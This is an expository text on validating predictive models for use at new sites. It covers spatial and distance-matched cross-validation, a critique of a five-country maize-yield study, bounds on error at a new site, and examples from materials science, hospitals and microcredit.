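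The method is available in CAST, a free package for the statistical language R. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it by predicting the number of plant species across South America, where the survey plots are clustered and much of the continent has none. Random folds gave much better scores than matched folds. The scores couldn't be checked against a complete map, but the matched folds came closer to the distances over which the model had to predict. Meyer and colleagues recommend also using the matched folds to choose inputs and settings. A large gap between random-fold and matched-fold scores can be a sign that the model relies on features that only identify places.

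### Testing the tests in the Amazon

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, tested all these methods in one experiment. They reproduced the Amazon simulation of Wadoux and colleagues, again with a random forest and 28 predictors such as climate and satellite data. This time they used four sampling designs: points spread at random, points that missed some areas, clustered points, and points from one region used to predict another. They repeated each design 100 times and compared the estimated error with the true error over the whole prediction area.

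Random folds worked when the training points were spread at random. When the points were clustered, the error estimates were too low, because the test points were much closer to training points than most of the map was. Spatial blocks gave error estimates that were much too high when the points were spread at random or nearly so. In every design except the move to a new region, the blocks put test points farther from the training data than the real prediction locations were. Distance-matched folds gave reliable estimates in the first three designs.

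All three kinds of cross-validation were too optimistic about the new region. Blocks and matched folds reproduced the distances between the training data and the new region much better than random folds did, but they could only rearrange data from the old region. If the new region is wetter than anywhere in the training data, no split can produce an equally wet test case. The relation between the predictors and biomass may also differ there, which a split of the old data cannot show. The estimates were closer to the model's actual performance when the team counted only the area of applicability, where the inputs are about as close to the training data as the test cases were in cross-validation.

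If a dataset covers ten university hospitals, leaving out each one in turn tests the model only on university hospitals. The error at a small rural clinic could be much larger, and splitting the data differently would not reveal this.

The table lists a suitable split for each common use. In every case, a probability sample from the target is better if someone can collect one.

| Intended use | What to hold out | What to watch for |
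|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospitals | Random patients, with all records of a patient together | The score doesn't apply to other hospitals |
| Another hospital of a similar kind | One whole hospital at a time | Results can vary widely between hospitals |
| The same hospitals in later years | The latest years, fitting only on earlier ones | One change of equipment or policy can dominate the result |
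| Another country | One whole country at a time | Leaving out single hospitals would be too easy a test |
| A map with evenly or randomly spread training points | Random points | Spatial blocks would overstate the error |
| A map with clustered training points | Distance-matched folds | Check how well the distances match |
| A region with no training data | Whole regions or large blocks | The true error may be larger than any split shows |

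## A worked case: maize yields in five African countries

Adjei (2026) tested models that predict maize yield from satellite images, using 6,404 observations from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania and leaving out one country at a time. Food-security planners need such predictions because many African countries have few field measurements. Every model had a negative pooled R² on the left-out countries. These negative scores are real, but comparing them with simple baselines changes how they should be interpreted, and the evidence does not fully support Adjei's explanation for them.

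### Data, inputs and models

Yield is the weight of grain harvested per unit of land. It averaged 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria (955 observations), 1,918 in Malawi and 3,993 in Rwanda. Kenya and Tanzania had almost identical yield distributions.

Adjei compared three sets of inputs:

- Spectral features, calculated from the light that fields reflect in ten wavelength bands of the Sentinel-2 satellites.
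- Embeddings from Prithvi-EO-1.0-100M, a neural network that IBM and NASA trained on large numbers of satellite images. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 768, that summarises an image.
- Embeddings of the same length from ViT-Base, a general image-recognition network.

Both networks were frozen, meaning that Adjei did not train them further on maize fields. Adjei fed each of the three sets of inputs into three kinds of model, for nine combinations in total: ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), a random forest, and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one by one to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

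Adjei tested each combination in two ways. For the random test, Adjei shuffled all 6,404 observations into five folds. For the leave-one-country-out test, Adjei fitted the model on four countries and used it to predict the fifth. Adjei filled in missing inputs with medians from the training countries only, so this step leaked no information from the test country. A small weakness is that the software's default setting tunes the ridge regression penalty for accuracy on single left-out observations, which favours predictions for new fields in known countries.

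### Moderate scores in one test, negative scores in the other

In the random test, R² ranged from 0.17 to 0.30. On left-out countries, pooled R² ranged from −0.03 to −0.09. R² therefore fell by between 0.20 and 0.39 for every combination.

Averaging the R² of the five countries gives much lower scores. These are the results for the two neural networks:

| Inputs | Model | Average R² over five countries | Standard deviation across countries |
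|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | Ridge regression | −0.470 | 0.322 |
| Prithvi | Random forest | −0.634 | 0.696 |
| Prithvi | XGBoost | −0.594 | 0.587 |
| ViT-Base | Ridge regression | −0.500 | 0.384 |
| ViT-Base | Random forest | −0.546 | 0.545 |
| ViT-Base | XGBoost | −0.516 | 0.433 |

Prithvi with ridge regression scored −0.47 by this measure but −0.027 when Adjei pooled the predictions. The pooled score is higher mainly because its baseline, the average yield across all five countries, is a poor prediction for Nigeria or Rwanda.

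Adjei calls the random test "within-country", but this is misleading because the folds mixed all five countries. A model could raise its score simply by predicting higher yields for Rwandan fields than for Nigerian ones. A true within-country test would fit and score a separate model in each country.

### The Nigerian baseline by hand

Adjei also reports how well the training mean predicts each left-out country. For Nigeria its R² is −2.121, which takes three steps to reproduce:

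1. Average the yields of the other four countries, weighting each country by its number of observations. The result is about 3,034 kg/ha.
2. Subtract the Nigerian average: 3,034 − 1,256 = 1,778 kg/ha.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the Nigerian yields, 1,222 kg/ha, and square the result: (1,778/1,222)² ≈ 2.12.

A constant prediction does worse than the Nigerian mean only because it is offset from that mean, here by 1,778 kg/ha. Nigerian yields have a standard deviation of 1,222 kg/ha, so the constant's R² is −(1,778/1,222)² ≈ −2.12. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) is √(1,222² + 1,778²) ≈ 2,157 kg/ha, compared with 1,222 kg/ha for predicting the Nigerian mean.

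One such country can dominate a five-country average. If a model predicted 3,034 for every Nigerian observation and had an R² of zero in each of the other four countries, its average R² would be −0.42.

### How much of the random-fold score could come from recognising the country

The next two checks are this reference's own calculations from the paper's figures. The first measures how well yields can be predicted from the country alone. Predicting each country's own average gives an RMSE of about 1,563 kg/ha. The standard deviation of all 6,404 yields is about 1,830 kg/ha, so R² is 1 − (1,563/1,830)² ≈ 0.27. Differences between the five national averages therefore account for about 27% of the variance.

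| Prediction | RMSE (kg/ha) | R² against the average of all observations |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's own average | 1,563 | 0.27 |
| Nine models, random folds | about 1,530 to 1,670 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Average of all observations | about 1,830 | 0 |
| Nine models, country left out | about 1,855 to 1,910 | −0.03 to −0.09 |
| Average of the other four countries | 1,946 | −0.13 |

The best model in the random test was only slightly more accurate than using the five national averages as predictions, and the worst was clearly less accurate. Against that baseline, the random-fold scores would range from 1 − 0.83/0.73 ≈ −0.14 to 1 − 0.70/0.73 ≈ 0.04.

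Most of the random-fold score could therefore come from identifying the country, much as the central African biomass model seemed to identify locations. This is not proven, because a model could get the same score by explaining some of the variation within countries and missing some of the difference between them. Separate random-fold scores for each country, with the national average as the baseline, would show which is true.

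The Nigerian data may have made recognition especially easy. They come from *HarvestStat Africa* (Lee, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of official crop statistics for 33 countries. Its Nigerian figures are averages for whole states, so Adjei took the satellite image at the centre of each state instead of at a field. Nigeria has 36 states and a capital territory. With two seasons a year, six years of data could contain at most 37 × 2 × 6 = 444 state averages for maize, yet the study has 955 Nigerian observations. Some must be repeats or come from somewhere else. If they are repeats, random folds would put copies of the same observation in both the training and test data.

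### Scores against the training mean

The second check uses the training mean as the baseline, which has a pooled RMSE of about 1,946 kg/ha. Against this baseline, all nine models score slightly above zero, from about 0.04 to just under 0.10. The most accurate model's RMSE is about 5% lower than the baseline's.

So the satellite inputs did add a little information beyond the other countries' yields. Whether this helps a planner depends on what else the planner knows, and official statistics are often available. Davenport, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Testing spatial out-of-sample area of influence for grain forecasting models*, report an average official maize yield of 1,398 kg/ha for Malawi's districts between 1984 and 2017. This is 520 kg/ha below the Malawian average in Adjei's data. The average of all Adjei's observations is about 2,769 kg/ha, and leaving out a low-yielding country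 like Malawi can only raise it. The training mean is therefore at least 851 kg/ha too high for Malawi, so even an old official average would be a better constant prediction there.

The choice of baseline also affects one of Adjei's comparisons between inputs. Ridge regression using only NDVI, an index of vegetation greenness, had a pooled R² of −0.170. Adjei describes this as comparable to the −0.027 from Prithvi's 768-number embedding, since the gap is smaller than the standard deviation across countries. But that standard deviation mostly reflects how much harder some countries are to predict than others, which affects both models. Measured against the training mean, NDVI alone scores about −0.03 and Prithvi about 0.09, so only Prithvi improves on that mean. With five countries this difference could still be due to chance, but the results aren't evidence that NDVI alone works as well as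 the embedding.

Adjei fitted the models to the logarithm of yield and then converted their predictions back to kilograms, which may explain part of the negative pooled score. A model fitted this way tends to predict something close to the median yield, but squared error in kilograms is smallest at the mean, which is higher than the median when a few fields have very high yields.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the logarithms of all the yields followed a normal distribution, the median would be

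2,769 / √(1 + (1,830/2,769)²) ≈ 2,310 kg/ha

Predicting 2,310 for every observation would give an R² of −((2,769 − 2,310)/1,830)² ≈ −0.06 against the overall mean. That is within the range of the nine published scores. The real effect would vary by country, because lower predictions would reduce error in Nigeria, where the training mean is too high, and increase it in Rwanda. Fitting the models to yields directly, or correcting the converted predictions with training data, would show how much of the loss this choice caused.

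### Whether label shift is the main cause

Adjei concludes that the main problem is label shift, meaning that the distribution of yields differs between countries. The evidence is a comparison of log yields using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ. For normal distributions A and B with averages m and standard deviations s, it is

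KL(A‖B) = ln(s_B/s_A) + (s_A² + (m_A − m_B)²)/(2s_B²) − 1/2

The divergence was 3.93 from Nigeria to Rwanda, 2.69 from Nigeria to Kenya and 0.001 from Kenya to Tanzania. Nigeria and Rwanda differed most from the other countries and were the hardest to predict, while Kenya and Tanzania were the easiest.

This pattern shows that yields differ between countries, but not why, because the formula contains only the averages and standard deviations of the outcome and no inputs. As with the three hospitals that all had 50% infected patients, a different average outcome is compatible with covariate shift, label shift or conditional shift. Rwandan fields might have higher yields because their images differ, even if the relation between image and yield is the same as elsewhere. Or they might have higher yields than Kenyan fields with identical images.

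The countries with unusual yields had the worst scores, which is expected because any model whose predictions stay close to the training mean has a large offset error in a country with a very different average. This would happen under every kind of shift if the images contained little information about yield.

Strict label shift also requires P(X|Y) to stay the same. Fields that yield 2,000 kg/ha would have to look the same, on average, in Malawi and Rwanda. This is unlikely because the images also show local soil, terrain and field size. Adjei notes that fragmented plots and mixed crops make African smallholdings look very different from the large North American farms in Prithvi's training data, and these features probably vary among African countries too.

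Some of Adjei's suggested remedies point to conditional shift. They include adding data on soil fertility, fertiliser and other inputs, and the maize varieties farmers grow. Farmers in one country might, for example, plant a variety that produces more grain from equally green plants. Davenport and colleagues likewise list irrigation, management practices and labour costs among the factors that satellite data cannot capture directly.

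The way people measure yield can have the same effect. *Accuracy of Agricultural Data and Implications for Policy* (Adzawla, Setsoafia and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods among maize farmers in northern Ghana over two years. Yields averaged 1,545 kg/ha by farmers' recollection and 2,594 kg/ha by crop cuts, in which a team harvests and weighs the maize from a small measured plot. The difference of 1,049 kg/ha is larger than the 662 kg/ha gap between the Nigerian and Malawian averages in Adjei's data.

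Adjei took yields from Geyman, Ferris and colleagues' *GROW-Africa (Groundtruthing Remote-sensing for Optimizing Yield in Africa) Database, v1.0* (2025), which combines regional government statistics, household surveys and crop cuts. If the mix of methods differs between the countries in the study, identical fields in different countries would have different recorded yields. Comparing only observations made with the same method would test this.

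Adjei also proposes scaling yields by each country's average. This would remove an offset regardless of its cause, so even if it worked, it would not identify the type of shift either. A more informative test would compare yields across countries for fields with similar images, as in the method of Cai and colleagues. Comparing the model trained elsewhere with one fitted in Rwanda would also help by showing whether the images contain enough information to predict Rwandan yields at all.

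Label shift may still contribute to the failure. But a model could correctly predict a high national average if its inputs included the main causes of yield, the relation between those inputs and yield stayed the same across countries, and the training countries had enough similar high-yielding fields. The claim that no set of inputs could predict yields in a country with a very different yield distribution is therefore too strong.

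### Limits of the study

The study's limits, according to Adjei, include its use of frozen networks, a single composite image per growing season, coarse Nigerian data and only five countries. It also tried no methods for adapting a model to a new country. The single image matters because Prithvi was designed for a series, which can show when a crop turns green and ripens. A composite loses this timing.

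To check the effect of the Nigerian data, Adjei removed Nigeria from both training and testing. The models with spectral features still had negative pooled scores: −0.139 for XGBoost, −0.156 for the random forest and −0.278 for ridge regression. The poor Nigerian data therefore cannot explain the whole failure. Adjei suggests that ridge regression did worse because the training mean rose, which increased the error for low-yielding Malawi. But the test without Nigeria covered a different set of observations, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Testing on the same four countries with and without Nigeria in the training data would isolate its effect on the models.

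The Nigerian yields also need checking for errors. They are averages over whole states, which should vary less than yields from single fields, yet their standard deviation is 97% of their mean. In the official data of Davenport and colleagues, this ratio ranges from 44% in Burkina Faso to 60% in Kenya. Lee and colleagues mark suspicious values in their dataset but leave them in, so users must decide whether to exclude them. They also warn that surveyors in some countries skip areas where crops have failed, which makes the recorded yields too high in bad years.

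Even a series of images might not be enough. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) predicted US crop yields using embeddings from a newer Google DeepMind network that combines a year of satellite, radar and climate data. When trained on local US data, models using these embeddings were competitive with models using conventional satellite features, but they transferred less well to other places. Ma and colleagues did not test a network retrained on African fields, a possibility that Adjei leaves open.

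Training on more countries may also help. Davenport and colleagues used random forests to predict official maize yields in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Malawi and Somalia. Models trained on several countries were more accurate in a left-out country than models trained on one. Accuracy also tended to be higher in areas with high yields and medium to high rainfall, so adding countries may help least in dry areas where harvests often fail.

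Some African yield models score much higher than Adjei's, but on an easier test. Hobbs, Anttila-Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Country-Level Crop Yield Modeling for Food Security and Risk Mitigation*, used household surveys from six countries to predict average maize yields for small areas. These averages are less noisy than the yields of single fields, which makes them easier to predict. A single model for all six countries generally explained over half of the variation in yields. Hobbs and colleagues held out whole clusters of neighbouring observations, which is a stricter test than random folds. But the model had training data from all six countries, so its score doesn't measure how well it would predict yields in a seventh.

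## What a small number of sites can show

Adjei's maize study had 6,404 observations from only five countries. For predicting yields in a sixth country, the number of countries matters more than the number of observations, because all fields in a country share its farming practices, policies and survey methods. With more Kenyan fields, we could estimate the model's error in Kenya more precisely, but we would learn little about its error in Uganda.

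The extra cases can help very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the typical error of a blood-pressure model varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, and measuring it on 200 patients adds random noise of 1 mmHg. The uncertainty in an estimate of the model's average error over all hospitals is then √((4² + noise²)/number of hospitals).

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Total patients | Noise at each hospital | Uncertainty of the average |
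|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1 mmHg | 1.84 mmHg |
| 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 mmHg | 1.79 mmHg |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2 mmHg | 1.00 mmHg |

Having a hundred times as many patients would barely improve the estimate, while spreading the original 1,000 over 20 hospitals would nearly halve its uncertainty. Even a perfect estimate of the average would leave the next hospital's error uncertain by 4 mmHg.

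### The chance that the next site is the worst

Suppose a team finishes a model and then tests it, without further changes, on n sites that played no part in building it. Someone now wants to use it at one more site. The n + 1 sites are *exchangeable* if their order carries no information, so that any of them could equally well have been the one left until last. Each site then has the same chance of having the largest error. If there are no ties, the chance that it is the new site is

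1/(n + 1)

If a model has been tested at five sites, there is a one in six chance that it will do worse at the next site than at any of them. With nineteen sites, the chance is one in twenty. These probabilities don't depend on how the errors are distributed or how many cases each site has.

The formula gives no limit on how much worse the next site could be. If the largest error at five hospitals is 20 mmHg, the error at a sixth has a one in six chance of being larger, and the excess could be 1 mmHg or 30. That chance is an average over all the sets of hospitals the team might have drawn, so it doesn't shrink when the five errors happen to be similar.

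The model also has to be fixed before the test, because a guarantee that covers every model a team might choose requires many more sites. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) derived this requirement in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* for classifiers that can return several possible labels, such as a short list of diagnoses. Such a classifier fails in a domain if it misses some label too often there. Estimating the share of failing domains to within a margin ε, for every classifier of a given type at once, requires a number of training domains proportional to 1/ε², so halving the margin requires four times as many.

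This result assumes unlimited cases in each domain, so collecting more cases cannot make up for the missing domains. Tsibulsky and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with two or more inputs, no number of domains is enough for this guarantee without an assumption about how domains can differ. They showed that a finite number is enough if the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution that differs between domains only in its centre and overall scale.

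### Sites chosen for convenience

A team could make its sites exchangeable by drawing both them and the next site at random from a list of all hospitals that might use the model. Most teams instead use hospitals that already have good electronic records and staff willing to share them. If the model works better with complete records, its errors will be smaller at these hospitals than elsewhere, and the next hospital will have the largest error more than 1/(n + 1) of the time. Economists found the same problem in Opower's energy-conservation experiments, where the characteristics that influenced the choice of sites were correlated with the size of the effect.

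One can calculate how much a biased choice could matter. Suppose that every kind of site is at most Γ times as common among future users as among the tested sites, and at least 1/Γ times as common. In the worst case, the site with the largest error belongs to a kind that is Γ times as common among future users, and all the others belong to kinds that are 1/Γ times as common. The chance that the new site is the worst is then

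Γ / (Γ + n/Γ) = Γ² / (n + Γ²)

With Γ = 1, this is again 1/(n + 1). Raising Γ to 2 increases it from 17% to 44% for five sites and from 5% to 17% for nineteen. A team can't determine the right value of Γ from the tested sites alone, but it can compare those hospitals with a national register and judge whether a factor of two is plausible. If the target is of a kind that could never have entered the sample, such as a rural clinic when only university hospitals took part, no finite Γ is large enough.

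### Forecasting the error at a new site

Few teams can reserve enough sites for testing alone, so they usually have to use the same sites for both training and testing. In a leave-one-site-out test, each score comes from a different model, and each site helps train the models tested on the others. The simple 1/(n + 1) argument therefore doesn't apply.

A group of economists developed a method for this situation. They define *transfer error* as the error of a model fitted on one or more domains and tested on another. Because some domains are harder to predict for any model, the economists also divide the transfer error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the test domain. A *normalised transfer error* of 2 means that the transferred model's error is twice that of the best local fit. The comparison is demanding because the local fit is scored on its own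 training data.

The forecast takes three steps:

1. Choose how many domains, r, to use for training.
2. For every choice of r training domains and one other test domain, fit the model and record its transfer error.
3. Pool all these errors and take their 5th and 95th percentiles as the forecast interval for a new domain.

The economists applied this to 44 groups of experimental subjects, training on one group at a time and testing on each of the others, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors. To find out how often the interval contains the error for a new group, imagine adding that group to the table, making 45 rows for training and 45 columns for testing. Without the diagonal, the table has 45 × 44 = 1,980 errors. The 1,892 known errors make up 95.6% of these, and the rest all involve the new group.

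If the groups are exchangeable, the error to be forecast is like a random draw from the whole table. At least 95% of the known errors are no larger than their 95th percentile, so at least 0.95 × 95.6% = 90.8% of all 1,980 errors are no larger than it. At most 9.2% can lie above the interval and, by the same reasoning, at most 9.2% below it. The interval therefore contains the new error with a probability of at least 81%. In general, if the upper limit is the pooled errors' quantile τ and the lower limit is their quantile 1 − τ, the guaranteed probability is

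2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

For an upper limit alone, the guaranteed probability is τ(n − r)/(n + 1), which is very low when n is small and most sites are needed for training. With five maize countries and models trained on four, the guaranteed probability that the largest of the five errors is an upper limit for the error in a sixth country is only one in six. The true probability is probably much higher, but this argument cannot establish that. A 90% guarantee would require 19 countries for models trained on one country and 49 for models trained on four.

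### Predicting what a lottery is worth

The 44 groups, drawn from 14 papers, each contributed between 72 and 8,906 observations. Subjects stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a lottery with two possible prizes. The economists compared several ways of predicting this amount. One was cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model with four adjustable numbers that describe how people value gains and losses and distort probabilities. Another was a random forest, which has no built-in theory of how people choose.

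In ten-fold cross-validation within each group, the forest had a lower error than prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups, though prospect theory's error was on average only 1.06 times the forest's. Prospect theory did better when the models were transferred between groups. The upper limit of the 81% interval for transfer error was roughly twice as high for the forest, and the difference was larger still for normalised transfer error. The two intervals overlap, so the forest need not be worse in any particular new group, but its error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's and rarely much lower.

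The economists attribute the difference mainly to the lotteries, which varied from group to group. Suppose a model learns from a single lottery, which pays $10 or nothing with equal probability and which subjects value at $3. A decision tree can then only predict $3 for every other lottery. If the next group sees a lottery that pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11, the tree's squared error is 64. A simple economic model fitted to the first lottery predicts about $10.80, because it relates a lottery's value to its prizes and probabilities.

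One subset of the data is a good test of this explanation. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in 30 countries. Twenty-nine of them valued the same 27 lotteries, and the other valued 23 of those. In this subset, the two methods had indistinguishable intervals for transfer error, though a small gap remained in the normalised errors. People in different countries still valued the same lottery differently, which is a conditional shift, but it affected both methods equally. The forest did worse only under covariate shift, when it had to extrapolate to lotteries unlike those in its training data.

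The economists also predicted the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's from the lotteries alone, without anyone's answers. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than a constant prediction. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training group. For the three groups where it didn't, they predicted that the forest's error would be 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for the rest.

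The 81% guarantee depends on what counts as a domain. Thirty of the 44 groups came from one paper, so the guarantee applies to a new group drawn from a similar mix of papers. If the question is about a new paper, each paper should count as one domain, which leaves 14 domains and lowers the guarantee to about 65%. When the economists repeated their comparison with papers as domains, the forest still transferred worse.

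### Choosing a model by its scores on held-out sites

When a team uses held-out sites to choose a model, the chosen model's score at those sites tends to be too high. Suppose 20 versions of a model would all have an average R² of 0.10 at new sites, and that with five test sites, each version's measured average varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If chance affects each version independently, the best of the 20 can be expected to score about 0.19. The inflation is usually smaller than this because the versions are tested at the same sites, so their chance errors are correlated, but it doesn't disappear. An unbiased estimate of the chosen version's performance requires sites that had no influence on the choice.

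Choosing a model by its performance on held-out sites may not find the best one. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 neural networks to compare nine training methods on seven collections of images. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways. The table gives the results for ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training domains. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out Colored MNIST, an artificial collection of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain.

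| Cases used to choose the settings | Accuracy in new domains, seven collections | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases from all training domains | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of the fitting | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Cases from the test domain itself | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Validating on random cases led to better choices of settings than validating on whole domains, although most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. Leaving out a whole domain imitates the real task more closely, but a collection with four domains has only three left after the test domain is set aside. Each validation fit then uses two domains, and the choice depends on three noisy scores. That noise can outweigh the advantage of a more realistic test. Validation on random cases still underestimates the error in a new domain, even when it ranks the settings well.

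Neither approach is reliably better. In the lottery study, a random forest tuned by cross-validation within the training group transferred worse than one with default settings. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tested a rule for choosing settings that accounts for differences between the training domains. The rule gave no consistent gain on two datasets that were not used to design it, one of images and one of product reviews. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) chose models by their accuracy on a held-out training domain, which passed over many models that did better on the final test domain.

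Selecting models with labelled cases from the test domain gave the highest accuracy in the table, but nobody has those labels at a truly new site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still reports results from models selected this way, and says so. Such results can show what a method could achieve with perfect selection, but they overstate the accuracy a user without local labels should expect.

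### Held-out groups that are not really new

A long list of held-out groups can also be less informative than it looks. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on three large materials databases. For each test, they removed a whole group, such as every compound containing a particular element, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed group. In most tests, the models predicted formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements.

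In tests that left out one element at a time from one database, a neural network designed for crystals had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and XGBoost reached that level for 68%. But R² was low for oxygen and negative for hydrogen and fluorine.

To explain this, Li and colleagues examined whether the removed compounds differed from the training compounds in the features that the models use, and found that most did not. About 76% of magnesium compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well. When all compounds with five or more elements were left out instead, 92% of them lay in such regions. The models describe an element by properties such as its group in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so a missing element usually falls between elements that are in the training data. But in one database, 87% of oxygen compounds lay outside the well-covered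 regions. Predictions for these compounds had an R² close to zero, while predictions for the other oxygen compounds had an R² above 0.9.

Someone who saw only the 85% might conclude that these models can handle new chemistry in general. For the most part, the tests measured interpolation under a new name. A model that succeeds at nine similar hospitals may likewise have passed one test nine times. (Li and colleagues also tuned the models' settings on random samples of the whole database, which included the elements they later removed. This probably had little effect, but it means that the test groups were not fully untouched.)

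More training data did not solve the problem for the difficult elements. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free compounds made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. With 1% of the data, the errors were centred near zero, but with more data the models increasingly overestimated the energies. Over the same range, errors on new compounds of familiar kinds kept falling, so an analyst who checked only those errors would have thought the model was improving.

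Part of the failure was an offset error. The network's predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds, so they could help to rank materials.

### Conditions that all the tested sites share

Sites can differ in many ways and still share something that the target lacks. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used data from seven hospitals in Sichuan, China, to predict which of 21 pathogens a patient with a respiratory infection had. Their 15 inputs were all available at the first visit, such as age, occupation and time of year. With a random split of the 21,395 patients, the average AUC was 0.770 and the average F1 was 0.155. When the team left out one hospital at a time, these fell to 0.684 and 0.107.

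Results varied widely even within the province, with F1 ranging from 0.049 to 0.140 and AUC from 0.618 to 0.736. Hu and colleagues call their test "quasi-external" because all seven hospitals followed the same surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow over the same period. The spread between the hospitals therefore doesn't include the effect of a different protocol, and we can't tell from the seven scores whether the drop from 0.770 to 0.684 would be larger or smaller elsewhere.

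The team also excluded 2,161 people who had not been tested for every pathogen. Only 4.9% of them were severely ill, compared with 24.1% of the patients in the study. A clinic with mostly mild cases would therefore differ from all seven hospitals in the same direction.

With only seven sites, it is also easy to misread why a model scores well at some and badly at others. Ranking the hospitals by F1 gave the same order as ranking them by the share of patients with several infections, a rank correlation of 1. Seven hospitals can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so a perfect match with a single variable chosen in advance would rarely be due to chance. However, F1 tends to be higher where the pathogens are more common, regardless of how well the model ranks patients. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, and the published AUCs have a rank correlation of only −0.04 with the same share. Hu and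 colleagues rightly treat the perfect correlation as a hypothesis, not an explanation.

### More possible causes than sites

If a condition is the same at every tested site, the data can't show its effect. When conditions do vary, a small number of sites still provides little information about their effects, because n sites allow at most n − 1 independent comparisons. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) examined this limit using randomised experiments in seven countries on microcredit, small loans to poor households. It tried to predict the effect of access to loans on household revenue in one country from the other six.

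The countries differed in interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. These three variables, their squares and the interactions between them make nine site-level terms. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine coefficients remain unknown. Surveying more households in each country would make the estimates of the six average effects more precise, but it would not add a sixth comparison.

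Boyarsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sites and two variables. Suppose one site, (0, 0), has low interest rates and small loans, and another, (1, 1), has high rates and large loans, and the effect is 1.2 larger at the second. If the contributions of rates (θ₁) and loan size (θ₂) add up, then θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.2, but the data cannot separate them. At a target (2, 2), where both variables are twice as far from the first site, the effect must be 2.4 larger than at the first site. At a target (1, 0), with high rates and small loans, it is larger by θ₁, which could be any number. Combined with the data, the assumption that neither variable can change the effect by more than 1 narrows θ₁ to between 0.2 and 1.

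The same happened with the real countries. Limiting the size of each coefficient was not enough to determine whether loans would raise or lower revenue in Bosnia or Morocco, even with the further assumption that higher interest rates don't make loans more beneficial. The team then assumed that no square or interaction has a larger coefficient than any of the three basic variables. This narrowed the possible effects in Bosnia to between 37 and 127 units of revenue, which includes the 80 found in the experiment there. In Morocco the range was still −1,653 to 4,763, although the experiment there had found almost the same effect, 81. Morocco's lending conditions differed from the average of the other six countries mostly in ways that those six did not differ from one another.

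Even the Bosnian result is fragile. Accounting for sampling error widens the range to −1,070 to 1,407. In four of seven random splits of the data, no set of coefficients satisfied both the estimates and the assumptions. Under a weaker version of the last assumption, which compares each interaction only with the two variables it combines, the effect could be positive or negative.

Boyarsky and colleagues study the effects of a treatment, but the same limit applies to a predictive model whose accuracy depends on properties of the site. If a model overestimates risk at two of six hospitals, the cause could be their laboratory equipment, admission rules, coding software or region. Data from six hospitals cannot separate the effects of more than five such properties, or even that many if some always occur together. Adding a seventh hospital with the same equipment but different admission rules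 would help identify the cause more than adding thousands of patients from the first six.

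## How sampling density affects error and extrapolation

Thousands of extra patients from the same hospitals may also help little if few of them resemble the patients the model will be used on. A flexible model's error for a 90-year-old depends mainly on how many training patients were about 90, not on the total. The *local effective sample size*, n·p(x), measures this by multiplying the number of training cases, n, by their density near the input x, p(x). For example, a hospital might supply 2,000 patients, with 2% of them at each year of age around 60 and 0.25% at each year around 90. The local effective sample size is then 40 patients per year of age at 60 and 5 at 90.

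### How error grows where data are thin

Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, derived how error depends on n·p(x) for a model with one input. They assume that the outcome is f(x) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that f has a bounded slope, so it changes by at most 1 when x changes by 1. Their estimator is the function with this property that has the smallest squared error on the training data. In large samples, its error near x is at most of order

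(log n / (n·p(x)))^(1/3)

A simpler method, averaging the outcomes of all training cases within distance t of x, shows where the cube root comes from. The true values in this window differ from f(x) by up to t, which can cause a systematic error of that size. The window contains about 2t·n·p(x) cases, and averaging their noise leaves a random error of about 1/√(2t·n·p(x)). A narrower window reduces the systematic error but increases the random one. The total error is smallest roughly where the two are equal, at t³ = 1/(2n·p(x)). The factor log n appears because the bound must hold at every x at once.

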